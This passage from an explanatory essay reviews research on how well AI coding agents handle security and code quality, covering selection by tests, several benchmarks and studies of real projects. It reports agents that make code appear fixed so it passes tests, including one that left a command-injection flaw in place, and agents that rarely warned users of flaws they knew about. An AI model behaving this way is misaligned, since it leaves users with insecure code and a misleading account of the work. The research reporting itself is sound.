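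Statisticians have the same trouble with a holdout set that they consult repeatedly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, addresses it by limiting the information analysts get from the holdout set. They can use the training data freely, but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm that restricts its answers. In one version, the algorithm reports only whether a finding holds up, and it stops after a set number of failures. Nearly all the answers are then "it holds", so a short list of the exceptions is enough to record the whole history. This limits the number of possible histories, and so the number of different conclusions the analysts could have reached.

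By this reasoning, when an agent revises its code after each result, the number of possible histories can stand in for the number of candidates, the N that was missing from the rule of three. Suppose a team runs 1,000 random hidden scenarios every day for 180 days, learns only whether the program passed them all, and ends with a version that passes.

| Use of the hidden scenarios | Possible histories | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
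|---|---|---|
| One run, on the final version | 1 | 0.3% |
| 180 runs, at most five failures, with the limit set in advance | 1.5 billion | 2.4% |
| 180 runs, any number of failures | 2^180 | 12.8% |

The larger bounds allow for the worst case. The real failure rate may be much lower, but the team can't tell from its perfect score. If the team sees the number of scenarios passed each day, many more histories are possible and the bound is weaker still. A larger holdout set helps, but even the reusable method can handle only a limited number of failed findings. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that this limit grows with the square of the set's size, so doubling the set allows about four times as many.

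A software factory like the one McCarthy describes could rerun the same hidden scenarios for months. The scenarios lose their value as a test much faster if the agents receive a record of each failed run, because the agents can then fix that exact case. The old scenarios are still worth running, since they will show if an old fault comes back. The team could estimate how well the program will handle its next customers' requests by testing it on a random sample of last week's. If the agents revised the program in response to the results, the team would need another sample.

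## Security flaws in code that works

A secure program has to behave safely for every input an attacker might choose, but functional tests check only that it works when people use it as intended. A random sample of last week's requests can also miss security flaws, because it shows how the program serves ordinary customers and may not include any requests from an attacker.

Suppose the unguarded invoice service holds 100,000 invoices, numbered in order, and honest customers request only their own, so the service never fails in ordinary use. It would pass a test of 3,000 requests sampled at random from that use, and the rule of three would correctly put its failure rate on such requests below 0.1%. But an attacker looks for inputs that ordinary customers never send. A customer who owns ten of the invoices could write a short script that requests every number in turn. At ten requests a second,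 the script would finish in under three hours, and 99.99% of its requests would return somebody else's invoice.

Flaws like this are also hard to detect automatically, because the problem is a missing check. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, ran static analyzers, which scan code for known dangerous patterns without running it, on AI-written programs. The analyzers flagged a relevant problem in only 15% of the programs that passed their functional tests but failed a security test, and in 12% of the secure ones.

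### 450 tasks that never mention security

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough measurement of the gap between working and secure code. It uses 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts adapted from Java code at their own companies. Each vulnerability is the basis for three tasks, for a total of 450 in seven programming languages. In the smallest task, an agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw. In the next, it rewrites the whole files containing those functions, and in the largest, it rebuilds a source tree, usually of up to 8,000 lines.

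The specifications describe only what the software should do. An AI agent drafted them from the vulnerable code without seeing the fix. A second agent and five security experts then removed anything that required the flaw or revealed the fix. Hidden functional tests check whether the resulting software works, and hidden security tests carry out a real attack on it while it runs. The experts rewrote the tests for the public vulnerabilities because many of the original ones only searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed by adding a comment containing them. The researchers also pasted the lines of each fix into the vulnerable code as comments and dropped the task if this version passed its security tests.

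Six agents each tried every task once, so the results describe agent-written code in general and don't measure the effect of selecting code by how well it works. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Working solutions | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 410 (91.1%) | 113 (25.1%) | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 401 (89.1%) | 111 (24.7%) | 72% |
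| Qwen3.8-Max | 402 (89.3%) | 99 (22.0%) | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 392 (87.1%) | 96 (21.3%) | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 331 (73.6%) | 81 (18.0%) | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 411 (91.3%) | 74 (16.4%) | 82% |

Kimi-K3 produced the most working solutions but the fewest secure ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed far more functional tests than the others, yet its working code was about as secure as GLM-5.3's. Anyone who chose among these models by functional results would have learned almost nothing about how secure their code was.

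In one task, the agent had to rebuild a service that imports settings from an archive of YAML text files. Kimi-K3 wrote the service and 33 checks of its own, and fixed a bug that would have counted a corrupt archive as a success. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it read the files with the library's default parser, which creates any kind of object that a file names, so an uploaded file could make the server write to its own disk or contact an attacker's machine. All four hidden attacks succeeded. Kimi-K3 had tested carefully, but none of its test files were malicious. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe parser and passed both the functional and the security tests.

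In seven of the vulnerabilities, as in the invoice service, a user can reach other people's data by changing an identifier. Across all six models, 98% of the attempts at these tasks worked, but about 80% of the working ones had the flaw. The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts were both working and secure. They did worst at preventing the exposure of private information (0.7%) and at stopping an attacker from choosing which address the server fetches (2.4%). Wu and colleagues suggest that a good programmer adds a bounds check as part of writing the code well, whereas rules about who may see what depend on a policy that isn't in the specification.

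This explanation also supports a fair objection that part of the score measures whether agents can guess a policy nobody gave them. One specification called for a function that fetches whatever a web address points to, including files on the server's own disk. The security tests required the function to refuse any file outside one folder, but the specification didn't mention this restriction, and no model added it. An experienced engineer would probably have thought of it, though, since the function could otherwise return the server's password file. Whether the agent or the specification was at fault also makes little difference to a customer whose data leaks.

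The percentages also overstate how often agents write insecure code in ordinary work, because every task comes from a place where a real project had a serious flaw. For the public cases, the researchers also favored large projects with complicated fixes. The original vulnerable code is public, and the experts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol sometimes reproduced it from memory, including the flaw. Most of the authors work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications, but the model's middling result doesn't suggest it had an advantage.

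The share of insecure programs depends heavily on the tasks. On 80 smaller tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were insecure, compared with 72% in the table. For Claude Opus 5, the figure on the smaller tasks was 6%. Many of these tasks involve well-known security problems, such as how to store passwords safely. Current models therefore avoid most textbook mistakes in short programs, but they often miss flaws that the developers of real projects also missed.

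### Partial repairs and copied flaws

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an older benchmark that first appeared in December 2025, had similar results with weaker models. It used 186 feature requests from public Python projects. In each case, a developer had originally written the feature insecurely and someone later fixed it. The best of 12 combinations of model and agent software, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the requests and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. Of its working solutions, 79% were insecure.

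In one of these, the agent wrote the password check for Django, a popular web framework. Its function returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version does some dummy work first, so that every answer takes about the same time. With the agent's version, an attacker could time the answers to find out which usernames exist. A test that compares only the function's answers can't detect this timing flaw.

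Agents can also leave a flaw in place when their task is to remove it. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven kinds of agent on security tasks in Python, including repairs of known vulnerabilities. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the available functional checks but had a security flaw. Of these cases, 48% lacked a necessary protection, 31% introduced a new weakness, and 21% had a protection that was too weak. One agent, asked to stop attackers from injecting system commands, limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command unchanged. The code gave the right output on every test because the test inputs were harmless.

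These 170 cases (17% of runs) are probably an undercount, because people reviewed only the programs an automatic scan had flagged. On the other hand, every agent used GPT-4o-mini, which was already old and weak. Different kinds of agent often made similar mistakes, which suggests that the model or the tasks mattered more than how the agents organized the work.

Insecure code already in a project can also lead agents to write new flaws. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, hid a section of code in real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. They prepared two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere had the necessary safety check. Across 20 such pairs, agents wrote working and secure code 35 percentage points less often when the similar code lacked the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol,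 the rate fell from 91% to 42%. All five models tested showed the effect, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are among the newest in any of these studies.

The effect was much smaller when agents didn't need the existing code. In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web service in a project that already contained unrelated services. When the existing services were insecure, the rate of working and secure code fell by 3.4 points on average. When they were secure, it rose by 4.4. This may explain why *SoK* (2025) found almost no copying when researchers showed six models insecure examples. Flaws in that study increased by between 1.0% and 5.5%, which was not statistically significant. An agent seems to copy mainly when it has to study the surrounding code for its task, as it usually does in a large project.

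When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to explain their insecure code, the agents cited similar code elsewhere in the project in about three quarters of their answers. When asked instead to check their work for bugs, they identified the flaw in 70% of cases. But they had rarely warned the user about it at the end of the original task. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The researchers requested the bug check only from agents that had written insecure code, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agents would raise false alarms about secure code.

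Each of these experiments covers a single change. In a loop where every round starts from the previous round's winner, functional tests could miss a flaw in the first round and the AI could then copy it into new code in later rounds. Nobody has yet measured how quickly that would happen.

### Random flaws and systematic flaws

How much best-of-N can improve security depends on whether flaws vary between candidates for the same task. Suppose that 75% of a model's working programs are insecure, and agents make ten working candidates for each task. If each candidate independently has a 75% chance of being insecure, 94% of pools contain at least one secure program. If instead the model always writes insecure programs on three quarters of tasks and never on the rest, only 25% of pools contain one, however many candidates the agents make.

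Functional tests can't detect the flaw, so the team ends up with an arbitrary working candidate, which is secure 25% of the time in both situations. The team couldn't tell from its finished software which situation it was in. The difference matters once the team can recognize secure code, because selecting for it could raise the 25% to 94% in the first situation but couldn't raise it at all in the second.

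Repeated sampling can show whether a model's security flaws are random or systematic. Rahman and colleagues had 11 open models, most of them small, each write six programs per task for 899 tasks that came with functional and security tests. They also tested some closed models. In 86% of cases where a working program was insecure, so were all the other programs (at most two) that the same model had written for the same task with the same settings. Overall, 37% of the working programs were insecure, so if flaws had occurred at random, two other programs would both have been insecure only 14% of the time. Most of the flaws were therefore systematic. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the choice of model explained 6%.

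Two siblings are too few to show that a secure version would never appear. A model that writes the flaw nine times in ten would produce two insecure siblings 81% of the time, but it would also produce at least one secure program among 20 working candidates 88% of the time. Half the programs also came from a setting that makes a model's output vary little. Larger pools would therefore contain more secure programs than would be expected from the 86%, though perhaps only one or two among many insecure ones.

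Better selection can improve security only when the working candidates include both secure and insecure programs. In the same data, the six candidates met this condition in only 1,305 of about 9,900 combinations of model and task (11 models and 899 tasks), or 13%. In these mixed pools, a random choice among the working candidates was secure 54% of the time. The researchers' selector raised this to 74%. It has a language model read each program once as a security reviewer and once as a style reviewer, and measures where the security reviewer is less willing than the style reviewer to leave the code unchanged. Asking the same model whether each program contained a vulnerability, and choosing the one for which "yes" was least likely, did equally well.

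A gain of 20 points in 13% of cases improves the outcome for fewer than three combinations in a hundred, while choosing perfectly would have improved it for about six in a hundred. With only six candidates from models like these, the lack of secure programs was a bigger obstacle than the lack of a good selector. Frontier models also tended to repeat their flaws, according to the paper, but wrote far fewer of them on these tasks.

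Wu and colleagues made only one attempt per task with each model, but their data allow a similar check between models. At least one of the six models produced working and secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks (44%), compared with the 76% expected if the models had succeeded independently. All six did so for 19 tasks, compared with fewer than one expected on the same assumption. A team that ran all six and could recognize the secure result would still do much better than with the best single model, which succeeded on 25% of tasks. However, the team could not identify that result with functional tests alone.

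The same pattern appears within one model, as Claude Fable 5's failures depended heavily on the vulnerability, even when the amount of code to write changed. It secured all three versions of 18 vulnerabilities and none of the versions of 93. If its successes on the three versions had been independent, its average rates would have given about two vulnerabilities with every version secured and 63 with none.

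Choosing among working programs by some other score could be worse for security than choosing at random. Rahman and colleagues note that secure programs are typically longer because they contain extra checks. Selecting the shortest program would therefore favor insecure ones, by the formula for correlated qualities given earlier. Selecting the fastest might do the same where the checks take time.

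### Security reminders and security tests

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence asking for an implementation that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Insecure share of working solutions, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 47% |
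| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 73% |

The one-sentence reminder greatly improved security for three of the four models and hardly changed the number of working solutions. Part of the original failure therefore came from agents not applying what they knew. Even so, about half or more of the working solutions remained insecure, and the reminder did little to prevent flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data to withhold.

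Security advice helped less on the older benchmark. With a general security reminder, its agents produced solutions that worked and were secure 11.8% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues also told the agent exactly which kind of weakness to avoid, that share rose only to 15.1%. Having the agent first list the likely weaknesses gave 14.5%, but lowered the share of working solutions from 57% to 50%. Newer models may make better use of such advice, but the two benchmarks differ too much to be sure.

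In the web-service experiment, Sun and colleagues told agents to be careful not to bring in bugs from the surrounding code. Compared with an instruction to follow the existing style, this warning reduced both the harm from insecure surrounding code and the benefit from secure surrounding code. The agents apparently relied less on existing code altogether, without getting better at telling good examples from bad. In the C and C++ projects, a general reminder to follow security best practices raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 42% to 68% where similar code was insecure. Where similar code was secure, the rate reached 100%.

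Security tests give an agent more concrete guidance than a reminder does. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared code that models wrote from a description alone with code they wrote after also seeing functional and security tests. The researchers then ran hidden tests of related behavior and different forms of attack. Showing models the tests raised the share of programs that passed every hidden test by 19 percentage points on average. The share rose in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other two. With only 31 tasks, none of the study's comparisons was statistically significant.

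Programs that passed all the visible security tests were more likely to fail a hidden test if the model had seen the visible tests first. When models had not seen them, their programs passed all the visible tests in 213 of 465 runs, and 12 of those programs (6%) failed a hidden test. When models had seen them, their programs passed in 389 runs, and 73 of those (19%) failed a hidden test. The number of programs that passed every test still rose from 201 to 316, so the tests were useful as instructions even though they became a weaker check.

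Liang and colleagues also let models revise their code when a visible test failed. Starting from the same first drafts, one form of this feedback turned 80 failures on the hidden tests into passes and broke no program that had already passed them. But this kind of revision stops when the visible tests pass. In one group of 55 runs, every first draft passed the visible tests, so the agent revised nothing, although five of the programs failed the hidden tests. Allowing more rounds would not have helped. A test suite used to choose between programs likewise can't rule out flaws it doesn't test for. The section on better ways to choose discusses which security checks to add.

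### Comparing agents with people

People also write insecure code, and the two large benchmarks can't show whether agents do better. Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a developer had first written insecurely, so the human success rate on those first attempts is zero. Wu and colleagues also started from known flaws in existing projects. If an agent secures a quarter of such tasks, that doesn't show it writes safer code than developers generally do. A fair test would give the same tasks to agents and to developers who didn't know that security was the subject.

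The existing direct comparisons are old and use early coding assistants. *GenSIaC* (2025) reports that Sandoval and colleagues had 58 computer science students write a linked list, a basic data structure, in C. Students with an AI assistant produced code that worked better, and they introduced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a less reassuring experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people who used an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more often confident that it was safe. In another study the review covers, Asare and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot on situations where developers had introduced vulnerabilities in C and C++. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix, but less consistently than a human developer would.

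These studies don't establish that AI assistance made code much less secure, and none of them used anything like a current agent. The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found may matter more for generate-and-select development, where developers rely on a passing test suite instead of reading the code.

Code written by people has flaws too, and Sun and colleagues point out that even widely used open-source projects still contain vulnerabilities after many people have examined them. AI models are getting better at finding and repairing such flaws, according to benchmarks the researchers cite. A team could have a model audit the code its agents write, and attackers can use one to look for flaws in any code they can obtain.

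Flaws in AI-written code may be easier for attackers to predict, because many companies use the same few models. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, write web applications. They recorded which weaknesses tended to accompany each visible feature, such as a login page or a checkout, and used these records to predict the weaknesses of new applications without seeing the code. Even for a category of application that they had left out of the records, at least one prediction was right for up to 86% of applications on average.

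That is a lenient measure of success, and the weaknesses were warnings from static analyzers that the researchers did not test with actual attacks. The result still fits the evidence from repeated sampling. An attacker who knows which model a company uses can generate similar applications, study their flaws, and try to exploit the same flaws in the company's application.

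## How code quality changes as agents build on their own work

Most teams keep changing a program after they finish it. Agents will later edit whichever candidate a team keeps, so its quality includes how easily someone can change it. Technical debt is programmers' term for qualities of code that make later changes slower or riskier, and tests of current behavior do not measure them. The sprawling invoice service is an example because it has a separate copy of the lookup for each kind of customer.

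Suppose the service starts with one kind of customer and the team adds another in each round. Some candidates copy the existing lookup and alter a few lines. Others turn it into a shared function, which means editing code that already works and risking a failed test. If copying wins 19 rounds in a row, the service has 20 lookups, and an agent must edit all 20 when the tax rules change. If it gets any one edit wrong 2% of the time, it makes at least one mistake 33% of the time, compared with 2% for a shared function.

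By then the team can't tell from the scores what went wrong, because every candidate for the tax change starts from the same 20 copies. All of them take longer to write and are more likely to fail, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. To select for ease of change in the earlier rounds, the team would have had to try several future changes on each candidate or have someone read the code. Flint's objection that search never divides a program into understandable parts therefore applies in every round.

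### SlopCodeBench

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents keep extending their own programs. They wrote 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. An agent starts in an empty directory and writes a program for the first specification. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of its earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent decides how to organize the code. The agent never sees the tests.

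In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout its first version has a lot to rewrite.

Each agent produced only one candidate per checkpoint, so the results show how agent-written code changes over many rounds when nobody selects among candidates.

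The researchers measured erosion, the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few functions. They first calculated each function's cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in it, such as "if" statements and loops. They then gave each function a mass equal to its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

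In a program with one large function (complexity 12, 36 lines) and four small ones (complexity 3, 16 lines each), the large function's mass is 12 × √36 = 72 and each small one's is 3 × √16 = 12. Erosion is the large function's share of the total mass, 72 / 120, or 60%. An agent then adds a feature that needs four more decisions and 28 more lines. If it puts them all in the large function, that function's mass becomes 16 × √64 = 128 and erosion rises to 73%. If it writes a separate function instead, the program would pass the same tests but erosion would fall to 49%.

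Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. If a 200-line program has 50 duplicated lines and 30 wasteful ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 70 / 200, or 35%.

None of the 15 models solved any problem completely. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and at 66.8% it passed the tests for behavior that the specification explicitly mentions or shows.

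Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. It now read the options in its own loop, with two almost identical branches for each of seven options.

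Orlanski and colleagues have good evidence that agents' code becomes more tangled, but little evidence that the tangling they measured is what makes agents fail. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold, and the pass rate on explicitly specified behavior fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. But later features may be harder, and a program with more features is bigger however tidy it is. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.02) and only a weak one with its cost (0.17). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50).

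GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the newest models in the experiment, and both companies have since released stronger ones. Average erosion fell from 73% with GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7.

### Human projects and the same measures

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, using up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each. Average erosion was 34% in the human projects and 68% in the agents' programs, and average verbosity was 19% and 44%, respectively. The most popular projects were no tidier than hobby projects, so the gap doesn't come from comparing agents only with elite programmers.

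Erosion also grew faster in the agents' code, by 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.5 points per sampled commit in the human projects, where it rose in 53% of cases. These rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a commit might correct one line in a large, old one. The difference in average erosion is better evidence, though the agents' programs and the human projects also do different kinds of work.

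The verbosity measure may be somewhat unfair to agents, because the researchers based its 137 patterns partly on wasteful code they had observed and on social media complaints. However, those patterns became only 0.3% denser as the programs grew, while duplication rose by 96%, so the increase in verbosity came from copying, as in the invoice example. Copying is not always a mistake. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library, has a verbosity of 45% because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

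### Asking for cleaner code

In the main experiment, Orlanski and colleagues told the agents to solve the specification completely and do nothing else. They reran three models with an added instruction to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults.

| Model and instructions | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, basic | 64% | 46% | 11.2% |
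| GPT-5.3 Codex, cleaner code | 42% | 31% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4, basic | 51% | 33% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4, cleaner code | 28% | 24% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, basic | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, cleaner code | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |
| Human projects | 34% | 19% | – |

Much of the gap between agents' code and people's disappeared when the agents were asked for better code. With these instructions, the two newer models' code had less erosion than the average human project, and GPT-5.5's verbosity was close to the human average.

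The instructions mostly improved the initial code, though. Only GPT-5.4 finished with tidier programs than it started with. Across the prompts, quality still fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. At that rate, a 15-point initial advantage would disappear after about a dozen checkpoints, and a working product may go through hundreds of changes.

With the cleaner-code instructions, GPT-5.5 also passed every test at about 11 fewer checkpoints. Each setting was run only once, so part of the drop may be chance. If the drop is real, a team choosing between the two sets of programs by test results would have kept the messier ones. This would be an example of the negative correlation discussed earlier.

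### Passing changes that maintainers would refuse

Erosion and verbosity are calculated by formula, and someone who works on a project every day may judge its code differently. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers of three public Python projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main analysis included only those that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether an agent or a person had written each change.

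The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR, which evaluates AI models, scaled the agents' results to allow for this strictness, so an approval rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' passing changes.

Some of those changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else, so the result combines technical debt with ordinary false positives. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

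This is close to direct evidence about selection, because the project's tests served as the selector, passing or failing each change. Each model made only one attempt per task, but as shown earlier, more attempts at the same task don't change the mix of programs that pass. A team that resampled until a change passed should therefore expect similar objections from its maintainers. METR cautions that the agents couldn't respond to comments, which human developers normally can, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The changes were also small, with the human versions altering about 17 lines on average.

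Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of judgment for 21 small C++ projects in *Needle in the Repo*. Each task had hidden functional tests and a hidden check of the code's structure. In one task, the project can already read and validate filters, and the agent has to add support for a short form such as "status=open, priority=3". The agent can convert the short form and pass it to the existing validation code, or write a second parser with its own rules. Both solutions work today, but after the second, any new kind of filter will need changes in two places.

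Across 23 combinations of model and software, 36.2% of attempts passed both the functional tests and the structural checks, and 13.3% passed only the functional tests, so 27% of the working solutions had the wrong structure. Agents passed both on 53.5% of single-step tasks but only 20.6% of tasks where later steps built on earlier ones. The lowest rate, 4.3%, was on tasks that required keeping parts of a program independent of each other. Attempts also failed when the code didn't work, so these pass rates overstate how often structure alone was to blame.

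Some of the structural checks are debatable. In one task, 17 of the 23 systems failed a check because they wrote a separate one-line addition function for each type of number instead of one general function. The general version saves one line whenever someone adds a type. Many programmers would accept either, so the 27% partly reflects the researchers' own standards.

### FrontierCode

The newest models' results come from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. For the original version, more than 20 open-source maintainers defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects, and each task took about 40 hours of work, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. The grading combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria for correctness, style and project conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

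Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. A solution's score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any essential one.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
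| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models' scores were within eight points of each other on the older version but are spread over 22 points on the new one. Models that score almost equally on smaller changes can therefore differ widely when the changes are larger and the reviewers stricter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

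These scores include correctness as well as tidiness, and they are not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. They show that the strongest current models still fall well short of what maintainers want. Each task is a single change to an existing project, so the scores don't show how code changes over many rounds, and no one has published SlopCodeBench results for these models.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

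In real projects, people keep working on the code alongside the agents. He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Some developers store instructions for Cursor in a file with their code. The researchers searched GitHub for these files and treated the date of each project's first one as its adoption date. This gave them 806 projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), most of which had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

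Projects that adopt a new tool may be growing quickly anyway. To account for this, He and colleagues matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor, used the same main programming language and had been similarly active over the previous six months. They compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose complexity grew by 60% in the adopting projects and by 13% in similar projects over the same period. The estimated effect of adoption would be 1.60 / 1.13, a 42% increase in complexity.

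The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had adopted Cursor. Nobody can test this directly, but the groups' trends did not differ significantly in the months before adoption.

In the first month after adoption, projects added several times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Code quality showed a lasting decline, with static analyzer warnings up 30% and total complexity up 42%, though the share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly.

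The two measures that rose, warnings and complexity, are totals for a whole project, so they tend to be higher in bigger projects. When He and colleagues controlled for the size of the code, the rise in warnings disappeared and the rise in complexity shrank to 9%. Most of the extra debt therefore came from having more code, and only a small part from code that was more complex for its size. This is somewhat reassuring about the quality of each line, but the team still has more code to maintain.

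In the researchers' model, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the number of lines added later by about 22%, far too little to cancel the boost from Cursor. They think a more likely reason for the lost speed is that many developers became frustrated and used the tool less.

A settings file proves only that someone tried Cursor. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited that file also made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor was the cause. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make the estimates too low. The median project that adopted Cursor had only three contributors, and the agents date from 2024 and 2025. The data don't show whether anyone chose among several candidates.

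*Echoes of AI* (Borg and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence on the other side. It reports a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant, and others did so without one. New participants then extended that code without AI. The researchers found no significant difference between extending the AI-assisted code and extending the other code, either in the time it took or in the quality of the result.

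The experiment is better evidence on this point than a count of warnings because it assigned the code to the second group at random and measured how easily they could change it. But the first group's developers worked with their assistants and could correct them, and the second group made only one round of changes. The result suggests that AI assistance need not make code harder to extend when a competent person is involved. It is weak evidence about code that agents have extended many times with nobody reading it.

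### Which problems last

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems over time, using 302,579 commits from 6,299 public projects. Each commit was labeled as written or co-written by one of five AI assistants. The researchers ran static analyzers on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether any new problem remained in the project's latest version.

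Of the AI-written commits, 9.1% introduced problems, 484,366 in total. About 89% of the problems were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to understand or change but don't necessarily make it wrong. In a more serious case, Claude wrote code for ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, that ignores every error when it loads a file. The program keeps running after an error, which would make a later fault hard to trace.

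Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% remained at the end. The figure was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, so most problems seem to disappear early or not at all. Some count as fixed only because a developer deleted or rewrote the whole file. In a hand-checked sample, the automatic method was right 85% of the time about whether a problem remained.

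Liu and colleagues give no figures for human-written commits because they couldn't be sure which commits were free of AI, so their data can't show that AI-written code leaves behind more problems than human-written code. Static analyzers also miss problems with a program's overall design, including most of those Zhu and colleagues tested for.

### Cheap cleanup

Technical debt has traditionally been expensive because people had to fix it by hand. Merging 20 copies of a lookup might take an engineer a day, while an agent could do it in minutes. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $1.51 per checkpoint in SlopCodeBench, so a team could afford a separate cleanup after every change. If cleanup is that cheap, the mess left by each round may not matter much.

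The commit data offers some support for this. AI-written commits removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But they introduced more correctness problems than they fixed, and about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed. Agents seem to be good at small, repetitive repairs, but it is less certain that they can reorganize a whole program.

SlopCodeBench came close to testing routine cleanup with a prompt instructing agents to plan first, write a simple solution, check it, and then refactor (reorganize the code without changing what it does). With this prompt, average erosion was 10 to 21 percentage points lower, but it still tended to rise from one checkpoint to the next. The share of checkpoints where every test passed fell for all three models, by 3.6 points on average. A dedicated cleanup by a fresh agent might work better, but the researchers didn't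 try one.

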